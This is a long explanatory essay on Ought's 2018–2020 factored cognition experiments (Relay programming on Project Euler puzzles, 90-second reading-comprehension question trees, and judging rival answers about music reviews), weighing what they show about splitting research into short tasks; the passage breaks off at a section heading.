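# Ought's factored cognition experiments as evidence on splitting research into short tasks

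## Ought and the question its experiments asked

Ought was a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco that studied what its staff called factored cognition. This means solving a hard thinking task by splitting it into small, mostly independent pieces and giving these to many people, or many copies of an AI model, without showing them the whole task. Between 2018 and 2020 Ought tested the idea on human participants in four main experiments, using programming puzzles, school reading tests, music reviews and film reviews. Depending on the experiment, each participant had ten minutes, ninety seconds or a few hundred characters of text to work with.

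Andreas Stuhlmüller, a cognitive scientist who had done research at Stanford University, founded Ought and, according to a tax filing published by ProPublica, was its chief executive until August 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)*, which records a $525,000 grant, lists him as the founder. A later Ought staff page also listed Jungwon Byun as a cofounder, although she joined as chief operating officer in June 2019, after the first two experiments. Ought was small. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, expected its grant and one from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to pay for up to three new staff. It gave a further $1 million in 2019 and about $1.6 million in 2020. Ought later turned to software for language models, which it spun off as the company Elicit in September 2023 (Ought, 2023).

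Ought was interested in open-ended questions. Its 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* contrasts two tasks that sound alike, convincing Bob to buy a book and finding a book that will help him. The first is easy to check because Bob either buys the book or doesn't, but the second is hard to check because someone must first work out what he needs and what would count as help. Machine learning had made fast progress on tasks with a clear score and much less on tasks without one. When nobody can check a result, one can still try to check the thinking that led to it, but a busy person can only do that if the thinking is split into pieces small enough to follow.

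So Ought needed to know whether people could still do hard thinking when it was split into such small pieces. In mid-2018 Ought planned a first test with about five people to find out how much harder a question becomes when each participant is truly isolated than when one person does the entire breakdown alone. Ought's reports on its four main experiments contain no controlled version of that comparison, so they provide limited evidence about how much difficulty isolation adds.

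### Fifteen minutes and a hundred copies

In one thought experiment, you have fifteen minutes to answer a hard question, such as which policies would do most to curb climate change. You can hand tasks to a hundred copies of yourself, who run so fast that they reply before your time is up. Each copy has fifteen minutes by its own clock and can call on a hundred copies of its own. What questions could you answer this way?

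Labour is no longer the constraint. One layer of copies supplies 25 hours of work, two layers supply about 2,500 hours (more than a year of full-time work), and a third takes the total past 250,000 hours (over a century). Continuous thought is still scarce, because no copy thinks for longer than 15 minutes. Each copy also knows nothing about your question except what you put in your message to it.

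For some questions this hardly matters. If you need to know whether a fact appears anywhere in a hundred-chapter book, each copy can read part of the book and report back. Long multiplication can also be split into smaller multiplications and a sum. You can even ask one copy how best to split the question, then pass its plan to the others.

A problem from the middle of an advanced mathematics textbook is much harder to split into short tasks. A student normally reaches it after weeks of easier exercises, which build habits and half-formed concepts that the student would struggle to write down. None of the copies works for weeks, so someone would have to put what the student learns in that time into short messages. It is unclear whether that is always possible, even with a million helpers.

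Real participants can only approximate this. They differ in skill, and Ought had dozens of them rather than the thought experiment's million, so its experiments could test only small, shallow divisions of work.

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, cared about this question because of iterated amplification, a training scheme Christiano had proposed. People do many small thinking tasks, and a model learns from their answers or judgements. Many copies of that model then work together on questions too hard for any one of them. Developers train a new model to reproduce the group's answers at the speed of a single model, and the cycle repeats with copies of the new model. The hope is that the system grows more capable while its reasoning stays close to steps a person would approve. But if some important questions cannot be answered through small steps, the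 scheme will lose out to less careful ways of building AI, however many copies it uses. Ought used people instead of models to test whether small steps are enough, because it judged the machine learning of the time too weak for open-ended reasoning.

### Teams, crowds and factored cognition

Factored cognition differs from familiar ways of dividing mental work, though the two are easy to confuse. In a research group writing a literature review, for example, one member might read the papers while another does the statistics. Neither could do the other's job, but both know what the review is about. They can ask each other questions, notice when a result makes no sense for the project, and spend months learning the subject.

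Crowdsourcing uses an open call to get contributions from many outsiders. Contributors vary greatly in how much they know about the project. A Wikipedia editor can read the whole article and return to it for years, while a worker who labels photographs for a few cents each may not know what the labels are for. The labelling still works because someone who understood the whole project divided it into photographs beforehand, which is easy to do because each photograph can be labelled separately.

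At least in the strict form of factored cognition, nobody plays that part. The person who splits the question also has only a few minutes, and the person who receives a piece may not know what the larger task is. Ought (2018) wrote of "small, mostly context-free pieces" that people could supervise without knowing the big picture. The tasks of most interest also have no obvious places to divide them.

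Context here means what a person must know about the wider problem to do their piece of it well. Someone can do a self-contained task without that knowledge. Ought's talk on delegation gives the example of a person choosing between glasses and laser eye surgery. "Which factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss?" is self-contained, since anyone can read ten posts and list the factors. "Given these comparisons, what should I decide?" is not, because whoever answers it needs the comparisons and must know what this particular person values.

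Participants can pass work to each other in two ways. In a tree of questions, a participant sends out a subquestion, waits for the reply and uses it. In a chain, a participant stops partway and passes the unfinished work and notes to someone else, who continues. This is called a handoff, and it can lose context even when no rule forbids sharing it, because the notes may leave something out or take too long to read.

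### Producing answers and judging them

Ought first used a version of factored cognition called factored generation, in which participants split up the work of producing an answer. In March 2019, Ought moved to factored evaluation, in which participants split up the work of judging answers that someone else has produced.

Ought explained the difference between generating and evaluating answers with a small grammar exercise. In the generation version, a participant receives a sentence and lists all the nouns in it. In the evaluation version, the participant sees two proposed answers, "dog" and "cat", and picks the better one. The task is too small to need splitting, but it shows how splitting would work. To generate the list, one person could send each word to a different helper, ask whether it is a noun in that sentence, and collect the replies. To choose between two lists, that person would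 only need to ask about the words that appear in only one of them.

The same procedure extends to questions that the judge could not answer alone. Suppose that one expert advises against the eye surgery because of possible complications, and another recommends it because it pays for itself within ten years. The judge, who must choose between them, cannot tell who is right. She can ask a simpler question, such as which factors matter to the decision, and again receive two rival answers. If she cannot choose between those either, she can ask a further question, such as one about the contents of ten Reddit posts or a recent clinical trial, whose answer she or another judge can check by reading. That answer then settles the question above it, and so on up to the original one. If the experts are AI models that learn from the judge's choices, this training rewards honest answers to the hard question.

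Ought gave several reasons for the change. When experts or trained models can already answer a question well, rebuilding that ability from tiny pieces is wasted effort. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. And a judgement between two answers is more useful for training than a single good example, because it shows a learning system which of its attempts was better, while an example doesn't measure how far a different attempt falls short.

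The evaluation experiments needed judges who knew less than the experts, so Ought chose short texts, let the people acting as experts read them in full, and kept the texts from the judges. The judges' ignorance stood in for a future in which a person must assess advice from a system that knows far more than she does.

### The four experiments and their participants

- **Relay, September to November 2018.** Volunteer programmers took turns on mathematical programming puzzles, ten minutes each, and left their code and notes for the next person. By the end of the year, 98 people had signed up.
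- **Reading comprehension, November and December 2018.** In seven one-hour online sessions, groups of seven to ten people split up questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. They came from the AI company OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that works on AI risk) and similar organisations. Ought did not report paying them.
- **Music reviews, from March 2019.** Judges chose between rival answers to questions about a review that they could not read in full. The participants were mostly contractors, from a network that Ought had begun to build up.
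- **Film reviews, published in January 2020.** Ought's own staff wrote claims about film reviews and laid out the arguments for them, and outside participants judged single steps of those arguments. Ought did not state their pay, but it mentioned wanting to give them a steady supply of work, which suggests that they were contractors too.

The first two experiments were factored generation in the broad sense, because participants had to produce the answer themselves, although Relay did not require them to split the problem. The last two were factored evaluation.

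Ought described the 2018 experiments as exploratory, meaning that they were intended to improve its software, its choice of questions and its own intuitions, not to supply substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. It also called the film-review experiment exploratory. A reader who wants evidence from these experiments has to separate what Ought counted, such as problems solved or judgements collected, from what its staff came to believe while watching.

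### What volunteers share with Ought's participants

Volunteer research projects face part of the same difficulty. A volunteer may have two free hours a week, and someone who joins in the fourth month lacks the context the founders built up in the first three. If catching up takes most of those two hours, the project gains little from the new volunteer. A coordinator who wants to use many such people must either make catching up quick or find tasks that don't require it.

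Ought kept people from seeing the whole problem because it was modelling a way to train and supervise AI systems. A volunteer coordinator has no such reason, and can send every newcomer the research question, the plan and a summary of the work so far, limited only by how long these take to read. Unlike the copies in the thought experiment, volunteers can also come back the next week remembering some of the context. The coordinator who hands out the tasks usually understands the whole project.

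This makes Relay the closest match among the four experiments, because its players could see the full problem and everything earlier players had written, and their only restriction was time. The other three deliberately withheld text, so a failure there might come from a restriction that no volunteer project would impose.

In other ways Ought's participants had an easier job than volunteers would. Many of them already knew the research background or could program, and each of their questions had an answer that people could look up, verify or at least agree on. Research questions seldom do, and volunteers bring whatever skills they have. Ought's results, good or bad, would therefore not settle whether volunteers could do research in short tasks.

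The useful question for a volunteer project is narrower than Ought's. When people know the goal but have little time, how much of that time do they spend understanding earlier work and coordinating with others, and which parts of a research problem can they finish without doing so?

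## Relay programming: ten minutes each on one maths problem

Relay, the earliest of the four experiments, was a game in which players took ten-minute turns. Each player started from the code and notes the previous player had left, without having seen them before. Play continued until somebody found the answer or players stopped joining. The games took up about half of the roughly 100 hours that participants spent on Ought's experiments in the second half of 2018.

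The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, a programmer who had been reading Christiano's work on amplification and thought it would make a good game. In his version, the first player receives a hard programming problem by email and has ten minutes to write the email for the second player. He suggested that the first player might list three possible approaches, ask later players to investigate and summarise them, and leave another player to choose between them.

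Shlegeris wanted to know how much slower this would be than ordinary work, and how much the slowdown depended on the length of a turn. He thought ten-second turns would make the task impossible and two-week turns would make it much easier. For ten-minute turns, he considered two kinds of task that Relay didn't test. He guessed that building the visible part of a website would take him less than twice as long as usual, because the steps come in an obvious order and each person can improve the last one's code without knowing much else. But he doubted that he could translate a complicated English sentence into good French that way, however many copies of himself he had.

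### How a game worked

Ben Goldhaber, a contractor for Ought, built the Relay app and ran the games, with advice from the researcher Owain Evans. He took the puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles require both some mathematical insight and a working program. For example, one puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are about 190 million, so a player has to find a rule for counting them and then write code that applies it. The website checks final answers automatically, so it was clear whether a chain had succeeded.

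Players chose a puzzle from a dashboard and got a shared Google document for notes and a browser-based code editor. The app enforced the time limit but otherwise let players work as they liked, whereas the software in Ought's reading experiment forced participants to break each question into a tree of smaller ones.

Ought still expected the time limit to push players towards splitting up the problem. Someone who joins a complex puzzle late might need all ten minutes to understand it, so they can contribute only if an earlier player has prepared a self-contained task. Ought wanted to see whether players would realise this and start preparing tasks for each other, and what methods they would invent.

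The organisers compared Relay with the Polymath Project, a public collaboration among mathematicians that began in 2009 with a problem Timothy Gowers posted on his blog. Polymath contributors also build on the notes of people they may never have met. But they can think about a problem for as long as they like and return to it, while a Relay player got ten minutes on a puzzle and then had to leave it.

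### Four solutions from forty puzzles

Ought published two slightly different sets of figures for Relay, one in its December 2018 update and one in a fuller account in July 2020.

| | December 2018 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98 signed up | 103 volunteered |
| Turns | 281 | no figure |
| Total working time | about 47 hours | 48 hours |
| Puzzles started | 40 | 40 |
| Longer chains | 25 puzzles with at least five turns | 25 puzzles with more than five players |
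| Puzzles solved | 4 | 4 |

Ought did not explain the differences, and nothing important depends on them. An extra hour is about six turns, which a few late games or a slightly different way of counting could explain.

The players spread their work thinly. The average player took about three turns, and most players probably took fewer, because a small group took a large share of the turns. Players in that group couldn't stay with a puzzle they had come to understand, so they moved on to others. The average puzzle got seven turns, or 70 minutes, and fifteen of the forty got fewer than five turns, which is 40 minutes at most.

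### Why twelve hours per solution is misleading

The 47 hours spent on Relay produced four solved puzzles, an average of almost 12 hours each. Ought's organisers estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a puzzle alone. There are several reasons not to compare these figures, which would make Relay eight to thirty-five times slower than working alone.

The 47 hours include the work on the 36 puzzles that nobody finished, so a chain that stopped one turn short of an answer adds hours to the total but no solution. But the four solved puzzles were probably among the easier ones, and some of the others might have needed many more hours. If Ought had kept every chain going to the end, the average could have been lower or higher than 12 hours. Many chains also stopped before a good programmer working alone would have finished. If a puzzle should take one person up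 to 90 minutes, a chain's failure to solve it in 40 is weak evidence about handoffs.

The estimate for solo work is uncertain too, because it was the organisers' judgement and Ought did not report timing anyone who worked on the same puzzles alone. Shlegeris picked one Project Euler puzzle as an example and gave himself only a 75% chance of solving it within five hours.

Skill also varied widely. Ought found that some players could not have solved these puzzles even with unlimited time and no handoffs. If one of them has a turn in the middle of a chain, the chain may stall because that player lacks the skill, rather than because the work was split. The Relay total includes these players, but an estimate based on capable players does not.

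A fair test would draw its players from one pool and randomly assign some to work alone and the rest to take ten-minute turns on the same puzzles. Both groups would work until they had the answer or reached the same total time limit, and the organisers would count the failures in both. Without such a test, the results on individual puzzles are more informative than the average.

### Prize Strings, which three turns solved

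The blog post *#191* (2019) reproduces the rules of Prize Strings, a problem in which a school gives a prize for good attendance. Each day a child is on time (O), late (L) or absent (A). A child who is late more than once or absent three days in a row loses the prize. Of the 81 possible records for four days, 43 win the prize. Players had to find how many 30-day records win.

There are about 206 trillion possible records for 30 days, too many for a simple program to check one by one. The usual solution is to sort the winning records into six groups, according to whether the child has been late yet and whether the record ends in no absences, one or two. The size of each group can be calculated from the sizes on the day before. For instance, a record with no lateness that ends in two absences can only come from a record with no lateness that ended in one. After three days the groups contain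 4, 2, 1, 8, 3 and 1 records, and after four days 7, 4, 2, 19, 8 and 3, which add up to 43. A program repeats this step until day 30.

This makes Prize Strings easy to hand over. A newcomer who has read the rules needs only a short note giving the six groups and how each one grows. They can also check inherited code within seconds by running it for the four-day case and seeing whether it gives 43. Ought's players built on each other's work quickly and got the right answer in three attempts, or about half an hour, which is within the range the organisers expected of one person working alone.

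The organisers picked this puzzle as an illustration, so it isn't typical. But it shows that handoffs between strangers can be quick when the method is short to explain and the puzzle includes a test.

### Puzzles that players nearly solved

Empty Chairs is harder because most of the work is mathematics. In gamwe6's *Empty chairs* (2014), a copy of the puzzle, knights sit down one at a time at random places around a table, always leaving at least one empty chair between each other. The task is to find the average fraction of chairs left empty when no more knights can sit. With four chairs it is always a half, because the second knight must sit opposite the first. With six chairs, the second knight has three chairs to choose from. If he sits opposite the first, nobody else can sit and four chairs stay empty. If he takes either of the others, a third knight can sit and three chairs stay empty,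 so the average fraction is 5/9.

Players had to find the average for a billion billion chairs, correct to fourteen decimal places. No computer can simulate seating that many knights, and simulating smaller tables many times would not be precise enough, so the players had to work out a formula. Seven Relay players improved the solution one after another. They didn't reach the answer, though the organisers thought they had made significant progress.

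The players of *A Scoop of Blancmange* got closer. They had to find, to eight decimal places, the area that lies under a jagged curve, made by adding up smaller and smaller zigzags, and inside a circle that crosses it. After 13 attempts, or a little over two hours, their answer was off by 0.00000001, one unit in the last place. An error that small suggests that they had the right method and lost the last digit to rounding or a slightly coarse calculation.

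Project Euler doesn't accept nearly correct answers, so Ought counted this puzzle as unsolved, along with puzzles on which players had made little progress. The figure of four solved out of forty therefore leaves out a good deal of useful work. In a research project, a number correct to seven places might have been enough.

In Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, the shared document became so messy that new players probably had difficulty finding their way around it. Some of them spent their turns tidying it and writing down clear next steps. This work didn't directly advance the solution, but without it, later players might have contributed even less. Ought's figures don't separate time spent tidying from time spent on mathematics, so it's unclear how much of the 47 hours was spent on coordination.

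### A one-line bug and 41 players

The longest chain worked on Project Euler's *Step Numbers* puzzle. In a step number, each digit differs by one from the next, as in 45656. Players had to count the step numbers of up to 40 digits that contain every digit from 0 to 9. Forty-one people took a turn, which came to nearly seven hours of work and about one in seven of all the turns in the experiment.

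They made substantial progress, but one line of their code was still wrong when the last player finished. A working program helps show what that line did. Brumme's *Problem 178* (2017) builds the numbers one digit at a time. At each point, it needs to track only which digits have appeared, the current digit and how many digits are left. These can combine in at most 409,600 ways, few enough for the program to finish in under a hundredth of a second.

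The program keeps ten switches, one for each digit from 0 to 9, to record which digits have appeared. Brumme's code turns on a digit's switch as soon as it uses that digit, including the number's first digit. The Relay players' code left the first digit's switch off, so it would have rejected every number whose first digit doesn't occur again later, such as 9876543210. Ought's organisers thought this error probably contributed to the chain's failure, and said the players found it hard to locate in only ten minutes because the puzzle was large and complex.

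A small test could have exposed the error. A ten-digit number that contains all ten digits can't repeat any, so the only one that meets the conditions is 9876543210. The reverse order would start with 0. A correct program limited to ten digits returns 1, but code with this error returns 0. The test takes seconds to run, but the player needs a good understanding of the puzzle to think of it. Unlike Prize Strings, this puzzle doesn't include a worked total to check against.

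Each player who joined the chain had to choose between trusting the inherited code and checking it. Checking could take the whole turn, and a player who found nothing wrong would have added nothing visible to the solution. Trusting the code left more time for new work but left any errors in place. Ought mentioned as a general problem in Relay that it is hard to be confident strangers haven't introduced bugs earlier, and sometimes they had.

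A programmer working alone might also have lost hours to such an error. Relay had no solo comparison, so it cannot show how often handoffs make the problem worse. But someone who wrote all the code usually remembers which parts they tested and which they rushed, while a Relay player knew this only if earlier players had written it down.

### Ten minutes as a player saw them

One player later wrote that Relay felt like returning to their own project after a break, when poor notes on what they had tried and what to do next made it slower and harder to resume. The time limit and the other players added pressure to understand everything quickly.

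On some puzzles, the player could follow the earlier work quickly enough to add to it. On others, the player found a ten-page record of everything people had tried and no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the puzzle and the notes took the full ten minutes, which left no time to restate the puzzle in simpler words for the next player, who would have faced the same ten pages.

This player made the most progress when there was a clear next step, and gave the example of a puzzle that needed code to check quickly whether a number is prime. A programmer could write this code in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. The task takes one sentence to describe, the code takes in a number and returns yes or no, and anyone can test it on numbers they know, such as 97 (prime) and 91 (7 times 13).

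But the primality test was easy to hand over only because somebody had already understood the puzzle well enough to see that it needed one. The player also observed that not every task can be separated like this, because finding a bug often requires understanding both the puzzle and the code. Finding the error in the step-number program required both.

This is one player's memory, written down after the July 2020 account appeared, more than a year and a half after the games. It agrees with what the organisers saw in the documents, but doesn't show how many of the 281 turns were spent reading.

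### Habits the players developed

Players had no instructions about how to organise their notes, so they invented methods as they went. Several became common enough for Ought to record:

- Players marked parts of the shared document with square brackets or crossed them out, so that newcomers could tell what to read and what to skip.
- They used part of their turn to prepare the next one, by simplifying the notes and restating the puzzle in plainer terms.
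- They kept a list of tasks, marking which ones were ready to start and which still needed someone to make them more concrete.
- They wrote tests for separate parts of a solution, so that a later player could check a part without understanding all of it.

The last three seemed helpful to Ought, but it said it had not learned anything substantial about which ways of splitting work were most promising. It did not compare chains that used these habits with chains that didn't. The puzzles' histories give some support to the tests. Prize Strings came with a test and players solved it quickly, and a test on ten digits could have revealed the error in the 41-player chain.

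These habits also take time away from the puzzle, which is what most people who join a puzzle game want to work on. A player who spends six minutes tidying has four left to solve it. Ought found that players usually needed several turns before they learned to make a small contribution and leave things in better shape for the next person. Players averaged three turns each, so many must have stopped before that point.

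After the July 2020 account appeared, a reader suggested that every few turns, one player should do nothing but organise the notes. The player who had described the ten-page documents remembered at least one puzzle where people had thought of the same plan and written it into the document. Ought didn't report whether the plan helped.

More explanation isn't always better, either. Goldhaber pointed to an experiment in which people improved their use of a tool one after another and could pass on only limited information. When someone passed on a theory of why a method worked, the next person could do worse, and the researchers suspected that the theory had made people stop experimenting too early. If the same happened in Relay, a long explanation of a wrong approach would take time to read and also discourage later players from looking for a better one.

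### What the organisers concluded

In December 2018, Ought decided that it had used too many players and that they didn't know each other well enough, so it started running Relay with small, stable teams. This might have answered the main doubt about the first games, because team members could practise, learn each other's habits and find out whose code to trust. But Ought's next progress report, *What we do and why* (2019), contains no results from these teams, and neither does the July 2020 account. By then Ought had decided not to continue with Relay for the time being.

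After that account appeared, someone asked Goldhaber what larger question the experiment was meant to address. He answered that Ought had wanted a sense of how hard it is to solve problems through this kind of collaboration. If it had been easy, Ought might have held competitions between teams to find the best strategies. It wasn't easy, and he could not tell whether the reason was the puzzles, the mix of players, the software or something else. On the larger question, he wrote, "I don't think there's much to conclude."

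His reasoning also explains why Ought learned less from a failure in Relay than it would have from a success. If untrained strangers with ordinary tools had solved most of the puzzles, the obstacles could not have been very serious. But their failure could equally be because splitting hard problems doesn't work or because beginners were using poor software.

Goldhaber noticed while watching the games that players arriving at a long document didn't know where to look, so he wanted software that would let each player hide everything the next one didn't need. The games also led him to start planning split-up work by first deciding what each part should hand back to the person who asked for it. Whoever wrote the primality test, for example, knew that the result had to be a yes or a no. Goldhaber later used some of these ideas in templates for groups that make forecasts together.

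The opening summary of the July 2020 account states that the relay approach was less efficient than one person working alone. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that Goldhaber and Evans made in the discussion, that Relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient at Project Euler problems. They wrote "probably" because they had made no rigorous comparison, and they thought players might improve as they learned to split problems and coordinate.

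## Reading comprehension split into 90-second questions

Ought spent the other half of its 2018 experiment hours on a method with much stricter rules than Relay. Each participant saw one small question at a time, usually for 90 seconds, without the larger question it came from, whereas a Relay player could read the whole puzzle and all the earlier notes.

Ought held the seven one-hour sessions about once a week, with seven to ten people in each. Six of them were on SAT reading questions. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, which suggests that most sessions had closer to seven people than ten. They also used this time to discuss strategy and software problems, and Ought did not say how much of it went to the questions.

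Most participants worked in or near AI research and already knew why Ought wanted to split up thinking. Stuhlmüller later said that Ought chose a small, select group because it is easy to give people busywork that doesn't help answer the research question. Ought also changed the setup from week to week, so the seven sessions were not repeats of one experiment.

### How a question becomes a tree

The sessions ran on Mosaic, a web app that Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber had built for Ought earlier that year. Up to the middle of 2018, people had tried it only informally and one at a time. The basic design comes from a talk that Ought (2018) published, and it works like this:

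1. The software opens a workspace for the question and shows it to one participant.
2. The participant can answer the question, write notes on a scratchpad or ask subquestions.
3. Each subquestion opens a new workspace, which goes to somebody else. That person sees the subquestion but not the question above it, and can answer it or ask subquestions in turn.
4. Each answer goes back up to the workspace that asked for it. Once the top workspace has the answers it needs, a participant there answers the original question.

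A subquestion about a long text can't contain the text, so participants can include a pointer, a link that the next person can open. For example, someone can ask why a character in a novel crashed his car and include a pointer to the novel.

The experiments isolate participants because someone who works on a problem for hours builds up an understanding that they never write down, which a machine learning system therefore can't copy. If each workspace goes to a different person for a short time, everything that the final answer depends on has to appear in the workspaces.

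### An invented example

The following tree is invented. A 700-word passage describes a summer the narrator spent in her uncle's clock repair shop. The question is how her attitude towards him changes, and one of the four options is "from impatience to respect".

Alma gets this question with a pointer to the passage. She can't read 700 words in 90 seconds, so she asks the subquestion "How does the narrator feel about her uncle in the first two paragraphs?" and another just like it about the last two.

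Ben gets the first subquestion. He reads two paragraphs and replies that the narrator is impatient, because she counts the minutes her uncle spends on a single screw. Chidi gets the other subquestion and finds the sentence "He never hurried, and he never did a job twice." He isn't sure whether this praises or criticises the uncle, so he sends the sentence to Dana, who replies that it praises him. Chidi reports that the narrator has come to respect her uncle, and Alma uses both replies to pick the right option.

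The four workspaces in this tree take up to six minutes of work in total, about as long as one person would need to read the passage and answer. Using four people saves almost no time, because Alma has to wait for Chidi, who has to wait for Dana. Only Ben's 90 seconds overlap with someone else's work.

The tree also went smoothly. If Alma had asked only how the narrator feels in the first two paragraphs, Ben might have replied that she is hot and bored. He couldn't have seen that this answer didn't help, because he didn't know the question was about the uncle. And if the narrator's attitude had changed again in the middle of the passage, nobody would have noticed.

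### Six to 24 times as long

Ought compared the sessions with ordinary work only on time. It reported that reading questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes take a group at least one to two hours when split up this way. By those figures, splitting the questions takes 6 to 24 times as long, or about 12 times if the questions that were quickest for one person were also quickest for the group. The true figure could be higher, because the group finished only a few of the questions it attempted.

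Ought did not say whether the one to two hours are elapsed time or everyone's working time added together.

If the figure is working time, splitting a question takes 6 to 24 times as much labour. One to two hours of labour is enough for 40 to 80 workspaces at 90 seconds each. The group might still get its answer about as soon as one person would, because eight people who never had to wait for each other could do that much work in 8 to 15 minutes.

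If the one to two hours is time on the clock, the total labour was probably higher. In the second session, the group worked on five questions and the software spread the work evenly across them, so each question had one and a half to two people working on it at a time. One to two hours at that rate is 8 to 48 times the labour of one person working alone. If the whole group had worked on a single question for that long, the factor would be 42 to 240.

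Ought blamed the one-hour limit for the unfinished questions, which fits both readings. A question that needs more than an hour of elapsed time can't be finished in a one-hour session. But if eight people spent half the session on discussion, they would have about four hours of labour left, also enough for only two to four questions.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Ought didn't explain how it arrived at the 5 to 10 minutes or report that anyone had answered similar questions alone. It also didn't report how many answers were correct, so it is unclear whether the answers the group finished were as good as one person's would have been.

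The factor of 6 to 24 also combines the time lost to isolation and waiting for each other with the effects of writing everything down, time pressure and the participants' inexperience with the software. The comparison that Ought planned in mid-2018, between isolated participants and one person doing the whole breakdown alone, would have helped. That person would still have to write out every subquestion and answer but would lose no context, so any extra time a group needed would come from isolation and waiting.

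### Scheduling and time limits

Ought had expected a human manager to hand out the workspaces, but the job was harder than it had thought. If eight people each spend 90 seconds on a workspace, someone needs a new one about every 11 seconds, and the manager has to remember which questions are still waiting for replies. Sessions with several people became practical once Zak Miller, a web developer, added automatic scheduling to Mosaic. The scheduler kept two people from working in the same workspace at once, spread the work evenly across the top-level questions and made sure subquestions were finished before the questions above them.

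Spreading the work evenly across trees may partly explain why so few questions were solved, though Ought didn't discuss this. An hour's work that might finish two trees can leave five incomplete if it is spread across all of them.

In its early internal trials, Ought asked participants to hold back, for example by not using all their time or not opening too many pointers. They had to think about these rules as well as the question. Ought later dropped the rules and let participants do anything the Mosaic software allowed.

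Ought also came to doubt the 90-second limit, the main constraint. It forced people to split up their thinking, but it also made them work frantically, which may have made the questions harder than necessary. Ought became more optimistic about instead limiting the number of characters going into and out of each workspace, for example to 400, or about 70 words. Participants could then think for as long as they liked but still couldn't see the whole problem. Only the last session dropped the time limit, and Ought did not report whether it went better.

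If extracts from the passage count towards the 400-character limit, the 700 words about the clock shop fill at least ten workspaces, and someone has to combine the replies. Short messages make the work easier to automate later, but Ought had already guessed in its 2018 talk that the best length was somewhat longer than the one or two sentences in its own examples.

### Oracles and the size of the trees

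The number of workspaces grows quickly as a tree gets deeper. If everyone except those on the lowest level asks three subquestions, a tree with three levels below the top question has 40 workspaces, which take an hour at 90 seconds each. A fourth level brings the total to 121 workspaces and about three hours, and a fifth to 364 workspaces and about nine hours.

Ought added oracles, participants with full information and unlimited time who answer some subquestions directly. Watching people split a subquestion further teaches little if they could obviously answer it that way. Oracles answer those subquestions so that the other participants can spend their time on the ones that might be hard to split.

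Having oracles answer some of the branches makes the experiment cheaper but changes what a success means. If oracles answer half the branches, a correct final answer shows that splitting worked in the other half. The claim that splitting would also have worked in the oracles' half depends on someone's judgement. Ought reported no results showing how reliable that judgement was.

Ten months later, Ought wrote that producing answers in this way takes extremely large trees for any task of interesting complexity. It still thought oracles could avoid this problem if the experiment concentrated on the hardest branches. One way to find these branches is to let an opponent choose them and win by finding a case where splitting fails. This is close to having people judge rival answers, and Ought gave that similarity as one reason for its move to judging in March 2019.

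### A lasting group and its norms

Ought had concluded from internal trials before the sessions that it needed mostly the same participants each time, so that they could get better at splitting questions and improve their strategies. It drew the same lesson from Relay, in which many strangers took part. Participants in the Mosaic sessions talked in a group chat and built a shared document of strategies over several weeks. They also suggested almost all the improvements Ought made to Mosaic.

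The group still disagreed about basic matters such as how to use the time budgets. Each workspace came with a budget that the participant could spend or pass on to subquestions. Suppose Chidi has ten minutes for his branch and finds an answer he believes after two. He could return the other eight for use elsewhere in the tree or spend them on a second opinion. Returning the time helps if other branches are short of it, but is a mistake if his answer is wrong. He can't see the other branches, so he can't tell which is better, and the group needs a norm that everyone follows. By the end of 2018, participants had proposed norms but did not consistently agree on or follow them.

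Discussing norms is coordination overhead because it takes time away from answering questions. A lasting group might do it once and benefit for months, whereas a group that changes every week would have to keep repeating it. Seven sessions were too few to show whether the overhead would fall this way.

### Stuhlmüller's verdict

Stuhlmüller hesitated to draw any conclusion about factored cognition from these sessions. If he had to say something, he wrote, it seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The participants had finished only a few SAT reading questions, but he was confident that they could learn to solve them reliably with some more practice and more time for each question.

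Stuhlmüller also thought that the sessions had probably not reached the hard part of the problem, and his earlier talk helps to explain why. Participants who read an English passage rely on an understanding of English that took them years to acquire. In the invented example, Dana recognises praise when she reads it, and nobody has to break that skill into steps. The talk described a much harder task, in which people work out whether two sentences contradict each other mostly without using their own understanding of the language. They would have to build up the meaning of each sentence from the meanings of its parts. He thought finding the right steps for this was much harder than reading the sentences, but a system would need such steps to handle a language that none of its human judges knew.

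Ought planned to move its experiments toward smaller steps that would look more like an algorithm for reasoning about concepts. Stuhlmüller later admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in the talk, because most of its examples split up particular problems, such as estimating a quantity, while the eventual goal was to split up learning and reasoning in general. Success on the SAT questions would not have shown that general learning and reasoning could be split up either.

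Ought was more critical of its early experiments in its August 2022 *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session. Its staff recalled that choosing a suitable task, with SAT questions among the options, had felt about as hard as choosing the right way to split it. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether a simpler task would have worked or whether the method itself was at fault. The findings had seemed brittle to them because so much depended on their assumptions about the task.

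## Judging rival answers to questions about music reviews

In March 2019, Ought began an experiment in which judges chose between two finished answers to a question about music reviews, one of them deliberately wrong. The experiment soon took up more working time each week than volunteers had given Ought in the whole second half of 2018.

### Why Ought moved from producing answers to judging them

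One of Ought's four reasons for the move was the size of the trees in the reading sessions. If an opponent chose a single subquestion to explore at every level, a tree with three subquestions per workspace and five levels below the top question would shrink from 364 workspaces to six. Judges would then only have to follow the disagreement down to something small enough to check.

Ought also expected that checking an answer would often be easier than producing one. Summarising a critic's view of an album fairly requires reading the whole review, but a judge may need only one sentence of praise to reject the summary "the critic found nothing to like". It is harder to check a claim that the review never mentions the drummer, because nobody can confirm it without reading the whole review. But the judge can ask the expert who disputes the claim for a quotation about the drummer, and if none turns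 up, the claim probably holds. These shortcuts depend on having an expert who has read the whole review and wants to expose errors.

The other two reasons concerned machine learning. Ought didn't want to rebuild abilities that trained systems already had, and it wanted feedback that could rank a system's attempts, which a single example often can't do. Suppose the example answer to "List the nouns in 'The dog sleeps by the gate'" is "dog, gate", and the system answers "dog" on one attempt and "dog, gate, sleeps" on another. Each differs from the example by one word, so the example doesn't settle which is worse, but a judge can by choosing between them. Stuhlmüller also came to think that AI systems would probably have to learn from rewards to be competitive, although learning by imitation was easier to explain.

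### Christiano's version of the question

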